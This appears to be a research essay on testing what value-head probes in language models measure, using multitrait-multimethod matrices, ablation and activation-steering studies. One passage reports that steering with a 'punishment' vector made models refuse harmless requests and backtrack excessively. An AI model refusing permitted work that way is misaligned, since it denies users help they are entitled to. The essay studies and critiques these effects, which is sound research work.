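A value head's score can agree with another measure, such as the rollout rate, for reasons unrelated to whether the reasoning is correct. Suppose an answer checker marks correct answers as wrong when they are badly formatted. If a researcher uses this checker for both the training labels and the test rollouts, the head will agree with the rollouts partly because it has learned to recognise bad formatting. Psychologists use the term "method variance" for variation in scores that comes from how they were obtained rather than from what they are meant to measure.

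Method variance can be large. Campbell and Fiske discuss a 1937 experiment that measured hunger and thirst in rats with an activity wheel and with an obstruction box. When both drives were measured with the wheel, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87, about as high as the correlation between repeated wheel measurements of the same drive. But hunger measured with the wheel correlated at only 0.48 with hunger measured with the box. Anyone who had used only the wheel could have concluded that hunger and thirst were nearly the same thing.

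### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske propose measuring at least two attributes, which they call traits, by at least two methods each, and correlating every measure with every other. The resulting multitrait-multimethod matrix contains four kinds of correlation.

| Trait | Method | Name | Example from the rats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Reliability | Hunger in the wheel, measured twice: 0.83 |
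| Same | Different | Validity | Hunger in the wheel and in the box: 0.48 |
| Different | Same | Heterotrait-monomethod | Hunger and thirst in the wheel: 0.87 |
| Different | Different | Heterotrait-heteromethod | Hunger in the wheel, thirst in the box: 0.31 |

Convergent evidence requires a validity correlation that is clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing. For discriminant evidence, that correlation should exceed the correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method, and preferably also those between different traits measured by the same method. The pattern of correlations among traits should also be the same for every method. The validity correlation for hunger in the wheel exceeds 0.31 but not 0.87, so it passes the first discriminant test and fails the second. Campbell and Fiske found failures like this in most of the published data they examined, where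 method variance usually exceeded trait variance.

They also treat reliability and validity as two ends of a continuum, with reliability being agreement between very similar methods and validity agreement between very different ones. Agreement between two value heads that differ only in their random seed is close to the reliability end, so it is weak evidence of what either one measures.

### A matrix for a value head

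The simplest useful matrix for a value head has two traits and two methods, and each case is one prefix, cut partway through an answer. The traits are success from that prefix (C), which is the continuation value, and solvability of the question (D). The methods are probes on hidden states (H) and fresh rollouts (R). CH is the value head's score. DH is the score of a second probe, trained on the same hidden states to predict how often the policy solves the question. CR is the success rate of new rollouts from the prefix, and DR is the success rate of new answers written from the question alone. The correlations below are invented.

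| | CH | DH | CR | DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CH** | – | | | |
| **DH** | 0.80 | – | | |
| **CR** | 0.55 | 0.50 | – | |
| **DR** | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.70 | – |

The head's score is supposed to measure correctness, but it correlates less with the rollout rate from the same prefix (0.55) than with the measured solvability of the question (0.60), with which it shares neither trait nor method. The validity correlation of 0.55 is also lower than both correlations between different traits measured by the same method, which are 0.80 for the probes and 0.70 for the rollouts. Without these comparisons, a researcher could present the 0.55 as good convergent evidence.

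The solvability probe does better, because its correlation of 0.75 with measured solvability is higher than the correlations of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70, and lower only than the 0.80 between the two probes. The matrix cannot show whether the traits relate to one another in the same way across methods, because that comparison requires at least three traits.

Comparing correlations within and across methods gives a rough estimate of method variance. C and D correlate at 0.80 when both come from probes, 0.70 when both come from rollouts, and 0.55 on average when one comes from each. If all four measures are equally reliable, this suggests that sharing a method adds about 0.25 to the correlation for probes and 0.15 for rollouts.

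CR and DR may not be equally reliable. Suppose the researcher ran 8 rollouts from each prefix but 38 from each question, and that the true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The reliabilities are then 0.80 for CR and 0.95 for DR. Correcting for this noise raises the head's correlation with C to 0.55/√0.80 ≈ 0.615 and its correlation with D to 0.60/√0.95 ≈ 0.616. The head would then track both traits about equally, and its higher uncorrected correlation with solvability would be due to the smaller number of rollouts per prefix. Both corrected correlations are still below the 0.80 correlation between probes.

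A difference of 0.05 between two correlations could also be due to chance. With one prefix per question and roughly normal scores, a study needs about 600 questions for this difference to be twice its standard error.

A researcher who has only the value head can still run part of the test. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) describes "differential prediction", which checks whether a score predicts outcomes related to its own construct better than those related to another. For the value head, this means comparing 0.55 with 0.60.

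### Traits that ought to be correlated

A defender of the head could object that C and D are bound to be correlated, because solvability is the average of the continuation values over all the answers to a question. A high correlation between the head's score and solvability would then be expected even from a perfect head. This is correct, and the size of the correlation follows from the definition. Since V(s) averages to the solvability p within each question, the covariance of V(s) and p equals the variance of p, so

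correlation of V(s) and p = SD(p) / SD(V(s)).

Suppose again that the policy solves half the questions 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Once the answers are complete, the correlation is √(0.16/0.25) = 0.80, and it is higher at earlier positions. A matrix showing no correlation between C and D would therefore suggest a measurement fault.

The relevant comparison is therefore with the correlation that theory predicts, not with zero. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) recommends this comparison for benchmarks of model abilities. If the head responded only to C, plus noise unrelated to D, then

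correlation of CH and D = (correlation of CH and C) × (correlation of C and D).

With the correlations corrected for rollout noise, the right-hand side is 0.615 × 0.803 ≈ 0.49, but the head's correlation with D is 0.616. The head therefore tracks solvability more closely than its correlation with continuation value can explain. The partial correlation between the head's score and solvability, controlling for C, is 0.26. Without the noise correction it would be 0.36, because a noisy measure of C only partly controls for C.

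This excess can arise even when training works as intended. If the hidden states contain good information about the question but little about the particular answer, the best available estimate of continuation value depends heavily on the question's solvability. The matrix is still evidence against reading the score as a measure of reasoning, even if the head is the best possible predictor from those hidden states.

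Even when two traits are strongly linked, a score need not depend on both. In the original biographies that Klein used, 85% of the surgeons were men and 91% of the nurses were women. Yet removing the gender directions before training reduced the edit sensitivity of a logistic regression from 0.22 to 0.07, at equivalent accuracy.

Subtracting each question's average from all its scores removes the link between C and D, because solvability then no longer varies. *EviDial* (2026), which examines automated assessments of depression, illustrates how much this centring can change a matrix. Its traits are nine symptoms, its methods are five assessment protocols, and its scores indicate whether a symptom can be assessed. The average correlation was 0.738 for the same symptom under different protocols and 0.309 for different symptoms under the same protocol. Subtracting each participant's average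 lowered these to 0.620 and −0.069, so most of the agreement on individual symptoms remained but the association between different symptoms disappeared. The negative value is partly an artefact, because deviations from an average must sum to zero.

### Method effects particular to value heads

The answer checker is the easiest shared method to overlook, because researchers often use the same one for training and testing. They could instead train with a program that compares formulas and have people, or a different program, mark the test rollouts. If the correlation between the head's values and the rollout results falls, the first checker produced part of the original correlation. A token limit can also add to the correlation when unfinished answers count as failures, so the limit should differ between training and testing too.

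Two measures computed from the same rollouts can agree because they share the same random variation. Suppose a researcher estimates a question's solvability from the average of K answers, then uses the outcome of one of those answers as the measure of success. If the researcher repeats this on the same question, its solvability stays fixed, but the outcome and the average still have a correlation of 1/√K, or 0.5 with four answers. Campbell and Fiske describe a similar fault in a personality inventory that counted the same item towards several scales. Drawing separate rollouts, with new random seeds, for the training labels, C and D avoids this problem.

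Scores from different probes can also correlate because the probes share a token position or prompt template. If every probe reads the last token of a step, the scores may all reflect the punctuation or layout there. If every prompt includes the same instruction to put the answer in a box, the scores may reflect how close the policy is to writing the box. Scoring the same answers at several positions, and generating new answers under several templates, would show whether the correlations depend on these choices.

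The hidden states are the hardest part of the method to vary, because every probe uses them. Two probes can produce similar scores even if their weight vectors are orthogonal. Suppose a hidden state has two uncorrelated components with variances of 9 and 1. One probe adds the components, and the other subtracts the second from the first. Their weight vectors, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are orthogonal, but their scores have a correlation of (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.80. Rescaling the components to equal variance would remove the correlation in this example, but in a real model the components are also correlated with each other.

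Using different layers for the two probes makes them only slightly more independent. They are more independent if the second probe is trained on another language model's hidden states for the same text. Training labels are also part of the method. Subhnil and colleagues trained two probes on the same hidden states with different labels, and the probes ranked types of failure in opposite orders.

Probes and rollouts also share the policy. This is a problem only for claims about step validity, since a question too hard for the policy can lower both the head's score and the rollout rate. Campbell and Fiske make the general point that what one researcher treats as an unwanted method effect may be the trait another wants to measure.

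Completely independent methods are rare, and Campbell and Fiske accept that researchers may have to settle for "relative validity". If two methods overlap, all the correlations between them rise, including those between different traits, but how far the validity correlations exceed the others is still informative.

### Adding length, style, stated confidence and an outside grader

Length and style are two more traits in the matrix. Stated confidence and an outside grader work better as methods than as traits, because a researcher can ask the policy or another judge about each trait. The matrix then has four traits and four methods.

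| Trait | Probe trained to predict | Rollouts | Policy's own statement | Outside grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success from this prefix | The final outcome | Share that succeed | Chance that this answer will be right | The same, judged from the prefix |
| Solvability | The success rate on the question | Share of new answers that succeed | Chance of solving the question, before starting | The same, judged from the question |
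| Remaining length | The number of tokens left | Average number of tokens left | Number of tokens it expects to write | The same, judged from the prefix |
| Hedging | The rate of hedging words in the rest of the answer | Average rate in the continuations | How tentative it expects the rest to sound | The same, judged from the prefix |

Sixteen measures have 120 correlations between them. Of these, 24 are validity correlations, which link measures of the same trait by different methods, 24 link different traits measured by the same method, and 72 link measures that share neither trait nor method. If the head's score correlates more highly with the average length of the rollouts than with their success rate, length is a serious rival explanation. Three or more traits also let a researcher check whether the pattern of relations between traits is the same under every method. Campbell and Fiske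 advise including at least two traits that should be unrelated. For mathematics problems, one of these traits could be whether the story in the question is about money or travel, as long as the policy solves both kinds equally often.

The outside grader needs to make its judgments independently. In an assessment of trainee psychologists that Campbell and Fiske analysed, staff ratings of assertiveness correlated at 0.71 with teammates' ratings, while teammates' ratings and self-ratings correlated at only 0.46. The staff had seen the teammates' ratings before making their own, which may have raised the correlation, though the staff ratings were also averaged over several judges, and the added reliability could have raised it too. A grader of reasoning should therefore not see the head's score, the rollout results or, when judging an unfinished prefix, the final answer.

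A language model grader may favour the same style of writing as the policy. To guard against shared bias, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) uses human ratings of 300 responses as its main criterion and model ratings of all 2,500 as a secondary one, and no model rates responses from its own provider. Using different providers is only a partial safeguard, because their models may have learned similar preferences.

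### Existing uses on language models and text metrics

The closest precedent for the invented value-head matrix comes from automatic scores for summaries. *Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined 1,700 summaries written by 17 systems. Three experts had rated each summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Different experts' ratings of the same quality correlated at 0.40 to 0.81. But the same expert's ratings of coherence and relevance correlated at 0.65 to 0.71, so the experts may have had trouble telling the two apart.

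G-Eval, a method that asks a language model to rate text, distinguished between qualities less well. With GPT-4 as the rater, its coherence score correlated at 0.65 with expert-rated coherence but at 0.75 with both fluency and relevance. A user who saw only the 0.65 would think the score measured coherence reasonably well. With just 17 systems to rank, the difference between 0.65 and 0.75 could be chance, but G-Eval's scores for different qualities often correlated above 0.70 with each other, which also suggests it applies a general impression of quality to every question.

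*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) gave two personality questionnaires, with 300 and 44 items, to 18 models. For the instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM 540B, scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires had an average correlation of 0.90, which was 0.51 higher than the average for different traits. For the base model PaLM 62B, the same-trait average was 0.05, compared with 0.29 for different traits.

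The 0.90 is less impressive than it looks because the two methods were very similar. Both questionnaires used the same 1,250 combinations of a personal description, an instruction and a response format, and the researchers scored both by the probabilities of the response options. The combinations stood in for different test-takers, so a description that made the model favour certain responses could shift both scores in the same way. A value head has the same problem if its only validation comes from another probe trained on the same prefixes.

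Agreement can be much lower when the methods differ more. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compared two programs that infer psychological traits from text. Their scores for the same trait had an average correlation of 0.06, and correlations between different traits were similarly low. The paper attributes this to differences in calibration, but shifting or rescaling the scores by a constant would not change a correlation. Campbell and Fiske list other explanations for such a result. One or both methods may fail to measure the trait, or the trait may not be a single thing. The last explanation would also apply to "reasoning quality" if a value head, rollouts and human graders each measured it well by their own standards but disagreed.

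*Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a multitrait-multimethod framework in which the methods are changes to the prompt, such as paraphrase or translation. It excludes logic, arithmetic and code because its distance measures represent the meaning of a text as a position in space and assume that small changes in wording move it only slightly. Changing a plus sign to a minus sign breaks that assumption. The multitrait-multimethod matrix needs only correlations between scores, so the exclusion does not apply to it.

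### Factor models of method effects

Judging a matrix by eye becomes difficult with 120 correlations of varying reliability. Confirmatory factor models instead estimate the contributions of traits and methods together. They describe each score as

score = a × trait + b × method + error,

where a and b, called loadings, can differ between measures. *Evaluating the quality of survey and administrative data with generalized multitrait-multimethod models* (2015) explains why a model needs both the method term and the error term. They have very different effects on later analyses. Random error weakens correlations, while a shared method can strengthen the correlations between measures that use it.

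The invented matrix shows how such a model can fail. If the two methods are independent, the correlation between the traits themselves, free of error, is

√((0.60 × 0.50) / (0.55 × 0.75)) ≈ 0.85.

But the model does not determine how much of the other correlations comes from the shared method. In one solution, the shared method accounts for 0.33 of the 0.80 correlation between the probes and 0.06 of the 0.70 correlation between the rollout measures. In another, it accounts for 0.10 and 0.27. Both solutions reproduce all six correlations exactly, but the larger method effect switches from the probes to the rollouts. Statisticians call such a model unidentified. More prefixes would not help, because four measures would still give only six correlations.

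Larger matrices provide more information but do not reliably solve the problem. In *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data*, Marsh and Bailey fitted a general model with trait and method factors to 255 real and 180 simulated matrices. It reached a proper solution, one without impossible values such as negative variances, for only 24% of the real matrices and 22% of the simulated ones. *Estimation problems in the block-diagonal model of the multitrait-multimethod matrix* reports estimation problems in 17 of 18 published matrices.

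A simpler model has no method factors and allows the errors of measures that share a method to be correlated. In Marsh and Bailey's tests, it reached a proper solution for 99% of the real matrices and 96% of the simulated ones. Other simplifications make the method factors independent or leave one out. However, the assumption that makes the estimates stable may be false. For example, probes and rollouts are not independent methods if they share an answer checker. Marsh warned in the earlier *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data* that a method factor may not even represent a method effect. In a matrix for a value head, a factor common to all the probes could be a quirk of the hidden states or question difficulty, which the hidden states represent well.

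An older analysis of a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge attributed 61% of the systematic variance to a general factor, about 21% to whether items used words or pictures, and about 11% to the subject matter. Campbell and Fiske point out that the general factor could be real ability common to both subjects, or it could come from features common to both kinds of item, such as the multiple-choice format. Distinguishing between these explanations would require more varied traits and methods.

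Current guidance tries to keep the logic of the original matrix while adding formal tests. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, recommend measuring each combination of trait and method with several indicators, correcting the correlations for random error, and then testing Campbell and Fiske's comparisons statistically. They did this with data from 18,047 students on five traits, such as self-concept and achievement, in five school subjects. Correlations between the same trait in different subjects averaged 0.43, which was 0.28 higher than the average for different traits in different subjects, but only 0.04 higher than the average for different traits in the same subject.

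For a value head, the indicators could be probes at several layers and separate batches of rollouts. Batches of rollouts fit this approach well because their sampling errors are independent. Probes on the same model fit less well because they may share an error, which the analysis would then count as part of the trait.

Organisational psychologists call this problem common method bias and have written about it extensively. *Common Method Biases in Behavioral Research* (Podsakoff, MacKenzie and colleagues) reviews its sources and the remedies in study design and statistics. Much of this work concerns how people respond to questionnaires and does not apply to hidden states, but the design remedies do, since they amount to obtaining the measures in different ways. A more recent review, *Common Method Bias* (Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues, 2024), describes the bias in its subtitle as complex,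 widespread and "not easy to fix".

One statistical remedy covered in *Sources of method bias in social science research* (2012) is a marker variable, a measure that should in theory be unrelated to the traits of interest. For a value head, the marker could be a probe on the same hidden states that predicts whether a question is about money or travel. If its scores correlate at 0.20 with those of the other two probes, a common correction lowers the correlation between CH and DH from 0.80 to (0.80 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.75.

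This correction assumes that the method affects all the probes equally. Spector, Rosen and colleagues (2019), in *A New Perspective on Method Variance*, dispute this, arguing that several sources of method variance act on each measured variable. CH and DH could both have learned the answer checker's faults from their labels, but a probe for the topic of a question would probably not share those faults. The marker would then not capture that part of the agreement, and only changing the checker would reveal it.

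## What do interventions on the signal show?

A probe can predict success from a model's hidden states even if the model never uses the information the probe picks up. Correlational analyses can't show whether the model uses it, however well they control for shared methods. Researchers therefore change the hidden states while the model is writing and observe what happens to its answers.

Interventions alter a signal in two ways. Ablation removes it, for example by setting some coordinates of the hidden state to zero. Steering adds to it by replacing the hidden state h at one layer with h + αv, where v is a direction of length 1 and α sets the strength. Later layers then compute from the altered state.

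Steering by adding αv to a hidden state h also changes the score w · h of any linear probe on that layer by α(w · v), so a rise in the probe's own score follows from the arithmetic alone. Steering can shift other properties in the same way. If the direction for a confident tone has a cosine of 0.6 with v, steering by 10 along v also moves the state by 6 along the tone direction, and the tone could be what changes the answer.

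Intervening on a value signal can show that the model uses the signal and that the effect is specific to it, but not that the signal measures correctness. Similarly, if warming a thermostat's sensor by hand switches off the heating, the heating depends on the sensor. If warming other parts of the thermostat does nothing, the effect is specific to the sensor. But to test whether the sensor measures room temperature, someone has to heat the room and look at the sensor.

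### Zeroing the value neurons

Xu and colleagues looked for a small set of hidden-state coordinates, which they call neurons, that carries most of the information about success. The probability of success is a single number, so in principle very few neurons could hold it. After training their temporal-difference probe, they ranked the neurons by the total size of the weights leading from each one into the probe, then dropped the lowest. The AUROC hardly fell even when they kept only the top 1%, which they named "value neurons".

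This AUROC was measured at the end of the question, before the first token of the answer, where a score can reflect only solvability. Across four models and two benchmarks, the value neurons had an average AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.62 for question length. On one model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, question length did better than the value neurons on both mathematics (0.77 against 0.71) and multiple-choice science (0.65 against 0.63).

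Xu and colleagues ran the ablation on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had been further trained with reinforcement learning. Before ablation, it solved 75.2% of the MATH500 problems. They zeroed the top 1% of value neurons, about 36 of 3,584 coordinates, in one layer at a time. The table shows the model's accuracy after each ablation and after ablating 1% chosen in four other ways.

| What they zeroed | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
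|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value neurons | 37.0% | 13.6% | 29.4% | 1.2% |
| Random coordinates | 77.0% | 73.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Top coordinates of a next-token probe | 76.4% | 76.8% | 77.4% | 75.2% |
| Neurons with the largest weights | 74.6% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 75.0% |
| Neurons chosen by Wanda, a pruning method | 74.8% | 48.2% | 67.0% | 73.4% |

The model clearly depends on something in these coordinates. The next-token probe is a useful control because it shows that a trained probe's top coordinates aren't always ones the model depends on. A probe for question length would be a more relevant control, since length predicts success about as well as the value neurons do. If zeroing the length probe's top coordinates did similar damage, the value neurons might just be encoding question length.

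Xu and colleagues tested specificity by zeroing the layer 2 value neurons on other tasks. Accuracy fell by 40.2 percentage points on grade-school mathematics and 16.0 on multiple-choice science. It rose by 3.6 points on one test of factual recall and fell by 3.0 on another. Xu and colleagues suggest that the neurons may be specifically related to reward.

A model can succeed or fail at recalling a fact, so a general estimate of success should matter for recall too. The larger effect on reasoning than on recall therefore fits a signal needed for reasoning better than one that encodes value in general. It could also arise because the reasoning answers are longer. If the ablation gives every token a 0.3% chance of derailing the answer, a five-token answer stays on track 98.5% of the time, but a 300-token derivation does so only 41% of the time. Testing recall inside long answers, or reasoning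 that needs only a few tokens, would separate these explanations.

The contrast is also smaller in relative terms. On the recall test where accuracy fell, the model started at only 27.2%, so it lost 11% of its accuracy, compared with 19% on multiple-choice science. Xu and colleagues ran this comparison only in layer 2, where the ablation hurt mathematics performance the least. Measuring recall accuracy after zeroing layer 5 would be more informative.

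### What else the ablation could have damaged

A language model's hidden state often has a few coordinates with far larger values than the rest. Zeroing one of these changes the state much more than zeroing an ordinary coordinate. If 36 coordinates each have a value of 1, zeroing them moves the state by a distance of 6. If one of the 36 instead has a value of 50, the distance is about 50. The random control zeroes the same number of coordinates but probably changes the state much less.

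The damage can also spread to coordinates the researchers did not change. Qwen models divide each hidden state by its root mean square before using it. Suppose one coordinate is 300 and the other 3,583 are all 1. The root mean square is about 5.1, and zeroing the large coordinate lowers it to about 1, so every other coordinate is about five times larger after the division.

Xu and colleagues tested whether known outlier coordinates explain the result in layer 2. Zeroing coordinates with massive activations changed accuracy by no more than 1.4 points on any of three reasoning benchmarks. Zeroing "rogue dimensions", which dominate measures of similarity between hidden states, lowered accuracy by up to 11.4 points. Zeroing the value neurons lowered it by up to 40.2 points, so the known outliers don't explain the result in that layer. These controls don't cover layers 3 and 5, where the ablation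 did the most damage. Xu and colleagues still list two possible confounds, which are that the value neurons may overlap with large activations and that a probe trained on different rollouts might select different neurons.

They did find that the selected coordinates are fairly stable across models. The top 1% in the original model and the top 1% in its reinforcement-trained version shared about 44% of their coordinates, far more than chance would produce. A lasting value signal should produce this kind of overlap, but coordinates with unusually large activations would probably also survive fine-tuning.

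A better control would be to remove random sets of coordinates that change the hidden state by the same amount. Fujisawa and Kondo used this kind of control on mathematics problems in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*. They looked for features that distinguish Qwen3-4B from a version fine-tuned by reinforcement learning. The features reappeared when training was repeated with different random seeds, but the effect of ablating them was not detectably different from that of a random control of matched magnitude. These features are not value neurons, but the result shows that a stable feature can still fail the causal test.

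Researchers could also replace each coordinate with its average over many prefixes instead of setting it to zero. This keeps the coordinate's typical level but removes the variation that a value signal needs to distinguish promising from unpromising prefixes. If accuracy stayed high after this replacement, zeroing probably reduced accuracy by removing the typical level.

The size of the collapse is a reason to doubt that the ablation removed only an estimate of value. Without that estimate, a model might persist with a bad approach or skip useful checks, but it should still solve easy problems that don't require changing approach or checking work. At 1.2%, the model fails almost every problem. Removing something the model needs in order to function would also cause this, even if that component didn't encode value. Incoherent answers from the ablated model would suggest general damage, while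 fluent answers with poor decisions about when to change course would fit the loss of a value signal.

Xu and colleagues call the interventions preliminary, although they write in their conclusion that the experiments "confirm" a specific tie to reward. The more cautious description fits the evidence better. They also thank Nell Watson for an independent, preregistered replication that improved their understanding of the results, but they don't report what it found.

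### Dopamine neurons

In animals, some dopamine neurons fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2025) reported a related signal in Llama 3 70B as it learned reinforcement learning problems from its prompt. Xu and colleagues looked for such a signal during mathematical reasoning. They ran rollouts from the end of each paragraph of an answer and trained a second probe to predict how much the success rate had changed. They called this probe's most important inputs "dopamine neurons", based only on an analogy in function.

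In the examples, one coordinate in layer 5 peaks when the model finds a key step and dips where it makes an error. A measure of reasoning progress should behave this way, but a few examples can't establish that the coordinate does so consistently. Across all layers, the probe's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.281 with measured changes larger than 0.3. When the threshold was 0.1, the correlation fell to 0.152.

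The probe's inputs also contained information about later text, because Xu and colleagues rescaled each coordinate by its average and spread over the entire answer. A coordinate's value in an early paragraph therefore depends on what the model writes afterwards. Rescaling with only the text up to that point would remove this advantage.

One test of the link between value neurons and dopamine neurons zeroed the top 20% of value neurons in earlier layers of a 14-billion-parameter model. This shifted the peaks and dips of the layer 5 coordinate, while zeroing a random 20% left them mostly in place. If zeroing 1% can nearly stop a model from solving problems, zeroing 20% is likely to disturb many later coordinates. The test would need to show that dopamine neurons change more than other coordinates in the same layer.

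When Xu and colleagues used the second probe to choose among four candidates for each next step, average accuracy over three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for a random choice and 67.3% for P(True). This supports using the probe in search, but not the claim that it tracks correct reasoning.

### An axis built from games with feedback

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, started from feedback instead of correct and incorrect answers. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 conversations in the style of Qwen3-8B. In each conversation, the player rewrites a series of paragraphs to satisfy a hidden criterion, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after every attempt. The player works out the criterion at a randomly chosen paragraph and from then on succeeds on the first try.

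Jiang and colleagues took the first paragraph after this discovery and split it at the token that satisfies the criterion. In "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it", the split comes at the dash. They subtracted the average hidden state before the split from the average after it, then averaged this difference over all conversations. The resulting direction is the value axis. A passage's projection is the average cosine between its hidden states and the axis.

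The axis separated tokens before the split from tokens after it with an AUROC above 0.95 on 25 criteria that were not used to build it. But the tokens after the split always come later in the paragraph, so a direction that encoded only position could also separate them. Applying the same split positions to paragraphs that don't satisfy the criterion would test this.

The vocabulary associated with the axis is also ambiguous. Jiang and colleagues point to encouraging tokens such as the Chinese for "bonus points" and "figure out a way". But the two highest-ranked tokens mean "other issues" and "omission", and several others mean "again" or "next time".

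The axis did correlate with other signs of confidence. Qwen3-8B answered 455 questions from AIME, a mathematics competition, and was then asked whether each answer was correct. The projection was higher when it replied "yes" than when it replied "no". The order reversed when the question was whether the answer was incorrect, so the axis doesn't just track agreement. The projection just before the reply also separated confident from unconfident cases with an AUROC above 0.75. These tests compare the axis with the model's replies about its answers, not with whether the answers were right.

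The projection dropped just before the model wrote a phrase such as "Wait" or "Actually". At the same position, answers with such a phrase also had lower projections than answers without one. That comparison controls for length but not for the question, and harder questions probably cause more backtracking. Jiang and colleagues had ten answers to each question, so they could have compared answers to the same question.

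### Steering towards persistence

Jiang and colleagues then steered Qwen3-8B along the axis in layer 21. Steering upwards made the model more likely to say that an unfinished AIME solution would turn out correct, and less likely to backtrack. It also produced shorter programs with fewer comments. Steering downwards had the opposite effects, including long, rambling comments about the thinking behind the code. Steering at several later layers gave similar results.

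In one example from Jiang and colleagues, steering changed how much the model explained but left its answer wrong. The task is to decide whether repeatedly sorting parts of one string can turn it into another. Sorting "21" gives "12", so the right output for that pair is True. The program written without steering returns False. The shorter program written with upward steering uses the same algorithm and also returns False, as does the long one written with downward steering. Jiang and colleagues measured confidence, backtracking and verbosity under steering, but did not report accuracy.

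Some of the backtracking could be a reaction to the steering itself. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), models corrected themselves when researchers steered them with various features, but never did so in about 2,500 trials per model without steering. This could explain why downward steering increases backtracking, but not why upward steering reduces it, so the direction of the axis probably matters.

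Jiang and colleagues don't report steering Qwen3-8B in random directions by the same amount, which would show how much the choice of direction matters. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) includes this test on the same model in a different setting, where a user challenges the model's answer. Random steering changed how often the model gave up right answers and how often it corrected wrong ones, so it can affect how firmly Qwen3-8B keeps to an answer.

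The same study shows that a direction can control persistence without carrying information about correctness. The researchers steered Qwen3-4B along the difference between its average state when it kept a right answer and its average state when it gave one up. Caving fell from 6.1% to zero, but correction also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy stayed the same. Although the researchers built the direction only from right answers, steering along it also made the model keep wrong ones. Using a predictor of correctness to decide when to steer raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points for Qwen3-4B and 1.0 for Qwen3-8B.

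### Correctness, confidence or approval?

Only one test of the value axis has changed correctness itself. Jiang and colleagues took correct solutions to 225 programming problems, damaged each one in four ways, and measured the projection on the code. The correct version tended to score higher than each damaged version. The gap was largest when they shuffled the lines (1.05 standard deviations), then when they replaced variable names with single letters (0.69). Realistic bugs and syntax errors had smaller effects.

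Renaming variables consistently, a nuisance-only edit that doesn't change what a program does, moved the projection more than real bugs did. The axis therefore seems to depend more on whether the code looks orderly and familiar than on whether it works. This is easier to explain if the axis measures the model's confidence, since unreadable code may well be harder for the model to continue.

An experiment with arbitrary preferences separates reward from correctness more sharply. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of the model to pick a particular word, such as "accordion", from lists of unrelated words. The share of correct picks rose from 27% to 88%. The share of trials in which the preferred word had the highest projection also rose, from 21% to 36.2%, although nothing in the training referred to the axis. When they trained ten models to avoid a word, the share of trials in which that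 word had the lowest projection rose from 21.9% to 27.3%. Seeing the word often in training doesn't explain both results.

"Accordion" was the right choice in the training task, so a higher estimate of expected reward would be accurate there, even though the word is no more correct than the alternatives. The axis could therefore be a valid measure of value in the reinforcement learning sense without measuring sound reasoning.

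The effect also appeared in coding tasks, where the word gave no reason to trust the answer more. When Jiang and colleagues told the trained models to use the preferred word in function and variable names, the models wrote shorter programs with fewer comments. Words from other models' training didn't have this effect, and words that a model had learned to avoid made its programs longer. Shorter code isn't necessarily a sign of confidence, but steering upwards had the same effect.

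A small change in how the direction was built gave a different signal. Jiang and colleagues built a second direction, the "boundary" axis, by comparing the paragraph after the first +1 with the one that had earned it. After preference training, the boundary axis ranked the preferred word higher wherever it appeared. The value axis did so in the model's own reply (24.1% to 35.9% of trials) but hardly at all in the user's prompt (19.3% to 20.2%). Jiang and colleagues suggest that the boundary axis encodes how good something is in general, such as how likely it is to earn approval, while the value axis encodes the model's confidence in its own course.

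Both directions came from the same games, and a researcher could reasonably have called either "value". Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's belief about its current value has no precise definition, and that their method may have captured quirks of the games. They studied mainly one model and chose settings where they already had strong expectations about the result. On the evidence so far, "confidence in the current course" describes the axis better than "correctness" does.

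### The functional welfare axis

Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's it going?*, found a related direction by using reinforcement learning to train models in a maze of emoji chosen to have no emotional associations, such as a ruler, a card index and a receipt. One emoji earned a reward, another a punishment, and the third neither. From the trained models, Han and colleagues extracted one vector for moves that led to reward and another for moves that led to punishment.

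Steering with the punishment vector made models describe themselves more negatively, backtrack excessively, refuse harmless requests and express uncertainty. The reward vector had the opposite effects. The results held when Han and colleagues swapped the rewarded and punished emoji, and across model families and training algorithms. The vectors also worked in models that had not been trained on the maze, including models trained only to predict text. Han and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning used an existing representation of how well things are going for the system's goals, which they call functional welfare. They do not claim that the models experience anything.

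The reward and punishment vectors point in almost opposite directions, but part of this comes from how Han and colleagues computed them. Each vector is the average state for one outcome minus the pooled average for the other two. If the three averages were equally far apart, the reward and punishment vectors would already have a cosine of −0.5. In a discussion of his summary of *How's it going?*, Andy Han reports that the vectors also point in opposite directions when only the neutral average is subtracted from each outcome's average. Equally spaced averages would then give a cosine of +0.5, so this check is much stronger evidence that the two are opposites.

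The result most relevant to value heads, from the same summary, is that the reward vector was more active on correct answers to mathematics and general-knowledge questions and the punishment vector on incorrect ones, even among answers with similar confidence. Han infers that the axis tracks more than confidence. This comparison is a better test of correctness than the AIME comparisons with the value axis, but the vectors could instead be tracking how solvable each question is. Comparing correct and incorrect answers to the same question, within the same confidence bin, would address this. A separate limitation is that the bins control only for confidence as the researchers measured it.

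The vectors also need more testing on unfamiliar tasks. When a reader asked whether the vectors follow a run's total reward, Han replied that he expected so but did not know, and that the paper does not have very broad results outside its training setting.

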